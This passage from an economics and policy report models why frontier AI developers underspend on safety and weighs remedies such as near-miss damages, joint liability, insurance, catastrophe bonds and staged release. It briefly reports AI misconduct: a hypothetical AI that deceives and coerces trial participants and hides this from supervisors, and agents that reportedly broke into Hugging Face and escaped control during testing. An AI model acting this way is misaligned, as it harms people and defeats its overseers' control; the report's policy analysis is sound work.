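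Better safety technology can have a similar effect in a race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models countries competing to use a risky technology. It finds that making the most dangerous forms of the technology safer may reduce the danger less than expected, or even increase it, when competitors aren't using those forms. For example, a country might reject a system with a 10 percent chance of disaster and use a weaker one with a 1 percent chance. If research lowers the stronger system's risk to 4 percent, the country may switch, raising the chance of disaster from 1 percent to 4 percent.

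In Gan's model, more productive safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, but by less than it would without a race, because companies respond by speeding up. If safety research were 25 percent more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent if companies didn't speed up, but only to 66 percent when they do.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that when the ideal combination of policies is out of reach, correcting problems one at a time is still best under quite general conditions, but Lipsey disputes this. For safety spending, correcting one source will usually help, because most of the sources push spending down. It is more likely to backfire when that source was offsetting another. For example, letting founders sell shares early protects them from financial ruin but also removes a reason to refuse gambles.

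### How to avoid counting the same harm twice

Many sources that look separate are other descriptions of harm that the developer doesn't bear. The $3.0 billion gap in the running model is also the effect of the developer's limited assets (being "judgment-proof"), so adding another $3.0 billion for limited assets would count the same gap twice.

Diversified investors don't add to the gap either. The extra $2.3 billion that owners of the whole market would want spent on safety is already part of the $3.0 billion, because the harm to their other companies is part of society's harm.

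In this section's calculation, free-riding adds to the $3.0 billion because one developer's research reduces the separate risks of all five. In the earlier example, the developers shared one risk and one reputation, so the $3.0 billion already included the other four developers' losses, and free-riding accounted for $1.6 billion of it.

Losses from delay can also be counted twice. If a month of testing loses a developer $400 million of profit, that loss is a cost of the race. The resulting higher chance of running out of money is a further cost, but the $400 million itself should not be counted again.

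The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. One harm can have several of these features. Suppose a developer ignores half of a loss because it will come late, and has an independent 50 percent chance of escaping the rest because nobody can trace the harm. The developer still counts a quarter of the loss. Adding the two 50 percent reductions would wrongly suggest that it counts nothing.

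Some sources also partly exclude each other. Trout points out that the more one expects a disaster to turn the government against AI companies, the less one should expect the government to rescue them. It is therefore inconsistent to give full weight to both the hope of a rescue and the fear of a backlash.

Incentives multiply one another's effects only if they influence the same decision. Venture investors' appetite for risk and a manager's short time horizon both reduce safety spending if the manager does what the investors want. If a founder controls the company, the investors' wishes may hardly matter.

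### Which assumptions change the ranking

The next table shows how many billions of dollars below society's best level safety spending would be if each source were the only problem.

| Assumption | Harm developers don't bear | Free-riding | Short horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard case: $10 trillion of harm, five developers, managers who stay four years on average | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| $1 trillion of harm | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
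| 25 developers | 3.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Managers who stay two years on average | 3.0 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

The assumption most likely to change the ranking is the size of the harm. Unborne harm goes from the largest source of underspending to the smallest if a catastrophe would cost less than $2.5 trillion, and it disappears if the developer could pay for all the harm. This largely explains why other problems looked at least as important as limited assets in Trout's $20 billion test. For human extinction, valued at $80,000 trillion, unborne harm would reduce safety spending by $12 billion, far more than either of the other sources.

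Free-riding is the largest source of underspending only with more than 20 equal developers, and the frontier has far fewer. Short horizons are the largest source if managers stay less than about 2.3 years on average. Some heads of safety have left sooner than that, but the founders who control the largest budgets have stayed much longer.

The race is harder to rank because its effect depends on whether safety work delays a release. It would match unborne harm in the standard case if each dollar of safety spending cost a developer $19 in lost market position. A $100 million testing programme would reach that level if it delayed a launch long enough to lose $1.9 billion of profit, about a third of Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Research that can continue while the company releases models costs it little beyond salaries and computing power. The race may therefore be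 the largest source of the gap for tests that delay a release, but one of the smallest for research that doesn't.

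## Which corrections act on which source

Ending the race would mainly increase spending on tests that delay a release and would do little for research that doesn't, so no single reform is likely to close the whole gap. In this report's model, a reform can raise the developer's own loss from a catastrophe (L), make safety spending cheaper, or give the decision to someone other than the developer.

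### Damages for near misses

A court can't collect $10 trillion from a developer worth $500 billion. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes making the developer pay earlier, through punitive damages for accidents that did limited harm but could easily have been catastrophes. Courts would add these damages to the victims' compensation to reflect the catastrophe that could have followed.

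In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, so compensation comes to $10 million. If the court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm was $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants would receive another $20 million.

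The $2 billion covers the whole risk only if a near miss was certain. If the chance was one in ten, the developer would have expected to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. The award would have to be $20 billion to make up for the nine times in ten when no near miss occurs and nobody sues.

In the running model, suppose near misses are 50 times as common as catastrophes, and safety spending reduces both in the same proportion. The developer ignores $9.5 trillion of the harm from a catastrophe, so each near miss should cost it a fiftieth of that, or $190 billion. It then wants to minimize

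s + p(s)·(500 + 50·190) = s + p(s)·10,000

in billions of dollars, which is what society wants to minimize too. At $1.6 billion, where the developer used to stop, the next dollar now saves it $20 instead of $1. It continues to $4.6 billion, and by then the chance of a near miss is only 0.5 percent.

If near misses are rarer, each award has to be larger, and eventually the developer can't pay it:

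| Near misses per catastrophe | Damages needed for each ($ billion) | Damages the developer can pay ($ billion) | Safety spending ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 190 | 190 | 4.6 |
| 19 | 500 | 500 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 950 | 500 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 4,750 | 500 | 2.7 |
| 0 | – | – | 1.6 |

Weil accepts that the approach works badly if developers don't expect warnings. Another problem is that the cheapest way to prevent small accidents may do nothing to prevent large ones. If a cheap filter stopped nine in ten near misses but no catastrophes, and courts kept the award at $190 billion, the developer would spend only $2.7 billion to prevent catastrophes. Courts could limit this problem by awarding the extra damages only where the same precautions would have reduced both risks.

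The law is a large obstacle to using punitive damages as a correction. American courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award them, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil's example requires punitive damages of 200 times the compensation. If each near miss in the running model did $1 billion of harm and courts allowed nine times that in punitive damages, the developer would spend $2.3 billion on safety. Legislators could drop the malice requirement but would have less power over a constitutional limit.

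A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk needs such an estimate, and that a jury makes it after seeing how the system failed, so it knows more than a regulator could before release.

Near-miss damages also help with managers' short horizons, since a manager is more likely to still be in office when a near miss happens than when a rarer catastrophe does. They do less to correct the race between developers. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, OpenAI hurries in response, and OpenAI's next system causes an accident. No court would hold Meta liable for that accident.

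### Making developers pay for each other's accidents

Friedman would make the other developers pay whatever the liable developer can't. Each would owe a share based on its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from factors such as computing power and AI revenue.

In the running model, the developer that causes the catastrophe loses its whole $500 billion with or without the rule. But if it has four rivals of the same size, the rule makes them lose everything too. As in the example of a shared reputation, the five as a group would then want each to spend $3.2 billion. The rule increases safety spending only if they inspect each other and enforce what they agree.

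The rule also acts on free-riding. In the earlier calculation with five separate risks and shared research, the developers spent $1.6 billion in total when each acted alone, and society wanted $6.2 billion. If each developer also had to pay for its rivals' catastrophes, the first dollar of research would save it $25 instead of $5, and total spending would rise to $3.2 billion even without an agreement. With full cooperation it would reach $4.8 billion.

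Friedman wants safer developers to owe less. This matters in smaller disasters, such as a $1 trillion accident, after which the responsible developer would pay $500 billion and the other four an average of $125 billion each, with the safer ones paying less. It makes no difference in a $10 trillion catastrophe, which would bankrupt all five developers.

Making rivals pay could create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else bears part of the cost. Friedman's main answer is that rivals would pay nothing until the responsible developer had used up its own money. The developer would then be no more reckless than it is now, and the remaining cost would fall on companies that can watch it instead of on victims who can't.

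It is less certain that rivals would monitor each other. American nuclear operators had a similar stake in each other's safety from 1975 but did little to protect it until the Three Mile Island accident. To monitor each other, AI developers would have to open unreleased models to competitors or to auditors they all trusted. Friedman suggests explicitly exempting any resulting agreements from antitrust law.

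### Compulsory insurance

Trout contrasts two ways of making developers buy insurance. A broad requirement with limits of about $100 million would cover many companies and many small accidents, but insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. Trout prefers a narrow requirement of at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, which would apply only to the few frontier developers. They couldn't meet it through a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a pure captive would have little reason to restrain its owner.

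Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few might offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of that amount. Probably none would cover more than about $500 million, so developers would have to form a mutual insurer to get more, as nuclear operators did. If they refused, the government could make existing insurers provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

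A developer worth $500 billion can already pay $2 billion, so the requirement hardly changes L. It does add an annual premium and an insurer that can demand precautions. At the prices Trout reports, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. A developer that qualified for the lower price by being safer would save $80 million a year. That saving helps with short horizons but is small compared with a $3 billion gap.

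The power to refuse cover matters more, because a developer without cover couldn't operate. Trout also expects a mutual to pay for research that no single developer would fund. But if five developers each have a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and a $2 billion policy, the mutual's expected claims are $100 million. The first dollar of research would save it 10 cents in claims. Research into this catastrophe would pay for itself only if policies were above $20 billion, ten times the minimum Trout suggests. Research into more common accidents would pay for itself with smaller policies.

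Insurers may not know how to price the risk, though Trout points to cyber insurance, where claims in 2017 came to only 32.4 percent of premiums despite two major attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya. But those policies excluded many catastrophes, and Trout finds that insurers have done badly with dangers they hadn't thought of, such as the effects of a pandemic. An insurer that based its premiums crudely on the size of a developer's operations would still make a risky activity more expensive, and it could require particular safeguards without knowing exactly how much each one reduces the risk.

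Insurance works better with strict liability than with negligence. Under negligence, courts often compare a company's conduct with its industry's usual practice. A single insurer for the whole industry could then keep claims down by discouraging companies from raising that standard. Under strict liability, the insurer gains from every accident it prevents, so Trout prefers that rule. Weil also prefers it, because strict liability rewards developers for finding precautions that nobody uses yet.

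Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off. Many victims already have health or other insurance, so when the seller must insure against the same injuries, customers pay for duplicate cover through higher prices. If strict liability prevented $5 of injuries per customer but raised insurance costs by $8, each customer would lose $3.

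This is a strong objection to strict liability for ordinary injuries from AI products. It is weaker for catastrophes that harm strangers, because victims' own insurance covers little of the loss and prevention is worth much more. Trout's narrow requirement would exclude ordinary injuries.

Trout and Weil disagree about whether to cap AI developers' liability, as the United States capped nuclear operators' liability in 1957. Trout thinks a high cap would lower insurance premiums and do little harm, since developers probably stop adding precautions beyond some level of liability. Weil objects that regulators know how to make a reactor safe but nobody knows how to make a very capable AI system safe, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes. The running model supports Weil, because a developer whose whole loss was capped at $100 billion would spend nothing on safety.

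### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could provide some of the cover that insurers won't. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate fund and the developer pays them interest. If a defined AI disaster happens, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose their money.

Reti and Weil assume that investors expect to lose 2 percent of the fund a year and want an additional four to six times that amount, so the developer would pay 10 to 14 percent of the fund a year. Part of the rate would depend on an independent safety index. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

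The direct reward for safety would be small. If a developer paying $10 million a year for $100 million of cover halved its expected loss from 2 to 1 percent, its rate would fall from 10 to 5 percent, saving it $5 million a year. Even with $1 billion of cover, it would save only $50 million a year. The price might do more good as information, since shareholders, regulators and juries could see from it how safe investors thought each developer was. A failure to sell the bonds at all would also be a warning.

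The hardest part of designing a catastrophe bond for AI is defining the disaster. Waiting for a court ruling is accurate but slow, while a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of a certain amount of resources, may not match the real damage. Reti and Weil suggest that a measurable event could lock up the money until a court confirms who is liable, but this wouldn't help if the disaster stopped the courts from working. Investors may also want higher interest than on hurricane bonds, because an AI disaster would probably hit their technology shares at the same time. Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, so he has an interest in a market for these bonds.

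### When developers and regulators disagree about the risk

Making a developer pay for all the harm it causes still leads to too little safety spending if the developer underestimates the risk. In the running model, a developer that had to pay the full $10 trillion but put the risk at a tenth of its true level would spend $2.3 billion on safety instead of $4.6 billion. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) ask what a government should do about this when it can't observe what developers believe.

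In one model, a developer can release an AI system to everyone immediately or to a limited group first, and decides in a second period whether to continue. A tax equal to the harm that actually occurs produces the best outcome if everyone agrees about the risk. But a developer who is more optimistic than the regulator expects to pay less tax than the regulator expects to charge, so it releases systems that the regulator would hold back.

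The regulator could instead tax the harm it expects. This corrects for the developer's misjudgment of the harm to others, but an optimist also underestimates the harm to itself and overestimates the chance that a test will lead to a profitable release, so the ideal tax is higher for optimists. If the regulator asked developers what they believed, they would all claim to be pessimists to pay less. A single tax rate would be right only on average, and some developers would test on too many people and others on too few.

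Guerreiro and colleagues propose two steps that don't require the regulator to know what developers believe. When the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator first limits the system to a test group, then uses the results to either approve a full release or order the developer to withdraw the system.

To choose the size of the group, suppose a test on μ people reveals the risk with probability (μ/κ)^α, where κ is the number needed to be certain and α is between 0 and 1. Let N be the population and Λ the future gain per person from knowing the result, divided by the expected net harm today from each person in the test. The regulator wants to maximize

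ΛN(μ/κ)^α − μ

which gives

μ = κ(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α))

as long as this is no more than κ. With a population of 100 million, κ of 10 million, α of 0.5 and Λ of 0.06, the best test group is 900,000 people. A developer that ignored some of the harm and so used a Λ of 0.12 would choose 3.6 million.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of a developer voluntarily choosing such a test. Their approach also works when the developer has limited assets, because the regulator doesn't need to collect anything. They note that taxes in advance can work perfectly well in a 2025 model by Joshua Gans, which doesn't include private disagreements about risk.

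The result depends on the regulator's beliefs being reasonably accurate. The model measures welfare by those beliefs, so it can't show what happens when the regulator is wrong. Weil doubts that agencies understand frontier AI as well as its developers do. Compulsory insurance is a possible compromise, since a developer would have to convince an insurer that has its own money at stake.

A second problem is that testing may itself be dangerous. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that withdrawing a system stops the harm. If it doesn't, their rule only decides whether to allow the first release. Harm can also come before any release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal evaluation in July 2026. Preventing such harm would require approval before internal tests begin.

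### Rules that bind every competitor

Minimum safety standards act most directly on competition between developers. If each dollar of safety work also costs a developer a dollar in business lost to rivals, the developer spends $0.9 billion on safety. Requiring every developer to do the same tests removes that loss, because no rival can gain business by skipping them, but this only raises spending to $1.6 billion. To reach the $4.6 billion society would want, the standard has to require that amount.

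The developer would be about $2 billion worse off at that level, so the penalty for ignoring the standard must be more than that. If the regulator caught only half of violations, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion. A regulator that could block the release wouldn't need such a fine, provided the danger began with the release.

Developers can also meet a standard without becoming much safer. Weil argues that rules are good at enforcing known precautions but poor at making companies look for new ones, and that some rules will be too strict and others too lax. That is a good reason to keep liability alongside standards, but not to rely on liability alone, because it fails when a developer can't pay, doesn't expect to pay or would lose too much by falling behind competitors.

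In Gan's model of the race, where speed is itself the danger, a shared limit on the pace of development lowered the chance of catastrophe far more than a compulsory safety budget did. Such a limit also delays useful products. If only one country imposed it, foreign competitors could continue, and even at home it would be difficult to verify what developers do with internal models. Developers that agreed on a limit among themselves might need an antitrust exemption, which Weil is open to.

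### Paying for research that everyone can use

In the simplest case, public money meant to correct for spillovers replaces private money. When five developers share one risk and publish their research, they spend $1.6 billion on it in total. If the government pays for $1 billion of the same research, they cut their own spending to $0.6 billion and the risk doesn't change. To reach the $4.6 billion society would want, the government would have to pay for all of it.

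A compulsory levy avoids this. If each of the five developers paid $0.92 billion into a joint research fund, which none would do voluntarily, total spending would be $4.6 billion. Each developer's spending plus expected loss would be about $1.0 billion, compared with $1.3 billion when each acts alone, so all five would gain.

Governments can also reduce the replacement problem by funding exploratory work that developers wouldn't otherwise do. Weil suggests prizes, which pay only for results, as well as grants and government research. But neither a levy nor a grant makes developers use the findings, and some safeguards are expensive to run. The current sums are also small. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports a new AI research centre in New York with $55 million of backing, not all of it for safety.

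### Deferred pay and shareholder votes

Managers with short horizons would care more about later losses if their pay still depended on the company's profits after they left. In the earlier example, the $1 billion safety programme was worth $0.27 billion to a manager with a one-in-four chance of leaving each year. If the manager's pay stayed tied to profits for five years after leaving, the programme would be worth $0.91 billion to them. With six years, it would be worth $1.03 billion, which is more than it costs, so they would approve it.

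After the 2008 financial crisis, British and EU regulators made banks hold back part of senior managers' bonuses for several years. For an AI developer, deferred pay in the company's own shares would correct the manager's horizon but leave L unchanged, so spending would still stop at $1.6 billion. Deferral would hardly affect founders who expect to stay for decades. Pay in shares of the whole market would make managers consider harm to other companies, but would weaken their incentive to run their own company well.

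Giving diversified investors more voting power would address the part of the shortfall that comes from who owns the developers. Investors who own the whole market would want $3.9 billion of safety spending. BlackRock and Vanguard already let some clients choose how to vote the shares in their funds, which partly avoids fund managers' conflicts of interest. But these votes can't change policy at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, and they would do little at Anthropic, where a trust elects most of the directors. Giving investors control could also lower safety spending if it took power from founders or trustees who care more about strangers than investors do.

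### What developers can expect to pay in late 2026

None of the proposals for catastrophic liability is law in California, New York or the EU. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls this the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

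California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to IRMI. The act covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1427*, a developer can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, including for breaking its own safety framework. The section gives victims no right to sue.

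Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the fines alone change almost nothing. They are also too small to make near-miss damages work, since a developer facing a $190 billion award would risk a $1 million fine to hide the incident. Whistleblowers may be a better safeguard. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that New York lets them sue over retaliation.

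The reports could raise L indirectly by giving victims evidence for ordinary lawsuits. If this evidence raised the chance of proving a developer's responsibility from 50 to 75 percent, the developer's expected loss from a catastrophe would rise from $250 billion to $375 billion, and it would spend $0.4 billion more on safety.

The EU can impose much larger fines. Under its AI Act, it can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue for breaching its duties, or $1.8 billion for a company with revenue of $60 billion. That is close to the $2 billion that would make the developer in the running model meet a full safety standard, but the fine would create a similar incentive only if violators were certain to pay the maximum and the EU required that much safety work.

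From December 9, 2026, EU countries must also apply a new product liability law that covers software and doesn't require people to prove negligence. It raises what developers can expect to pay for injuries and damage to private property, but adds little to what they can expect to pay for a catastrophe that would bankrupt them anyway. The European Commission abandoned a separate proposed AI liability law in 2025.

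Guerreiro and colleagues cite efforts by major insurers to exclude AI from companies' policies, and Trout expects more insurers to do the same. A developer without cover pays for its own accidents, which gives it more reason to be careful, but it also loses an insurer that might have checked its precautions.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, may change expectations more than any of these laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses OpenAI of failing to cooperate with its investigation, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other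 incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

California's attorney general calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance and wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards since the Hugging Face hack.

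If California wins, developers will have reason to expect penalties for dangerous testing even when no catastrophe follows, which is part of what Weil wants. But the amount wouldn't depend on how bad the catastrophe could have been. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend heavily on how the court counted violations. A million violations would cost up to $2.5 billion. Having to give up profits might cost OpenAI little, because the company as a whole is losing money. An order to stop certain tests until better safeguards were in place could cost it much more, since its rivals could keep testing.
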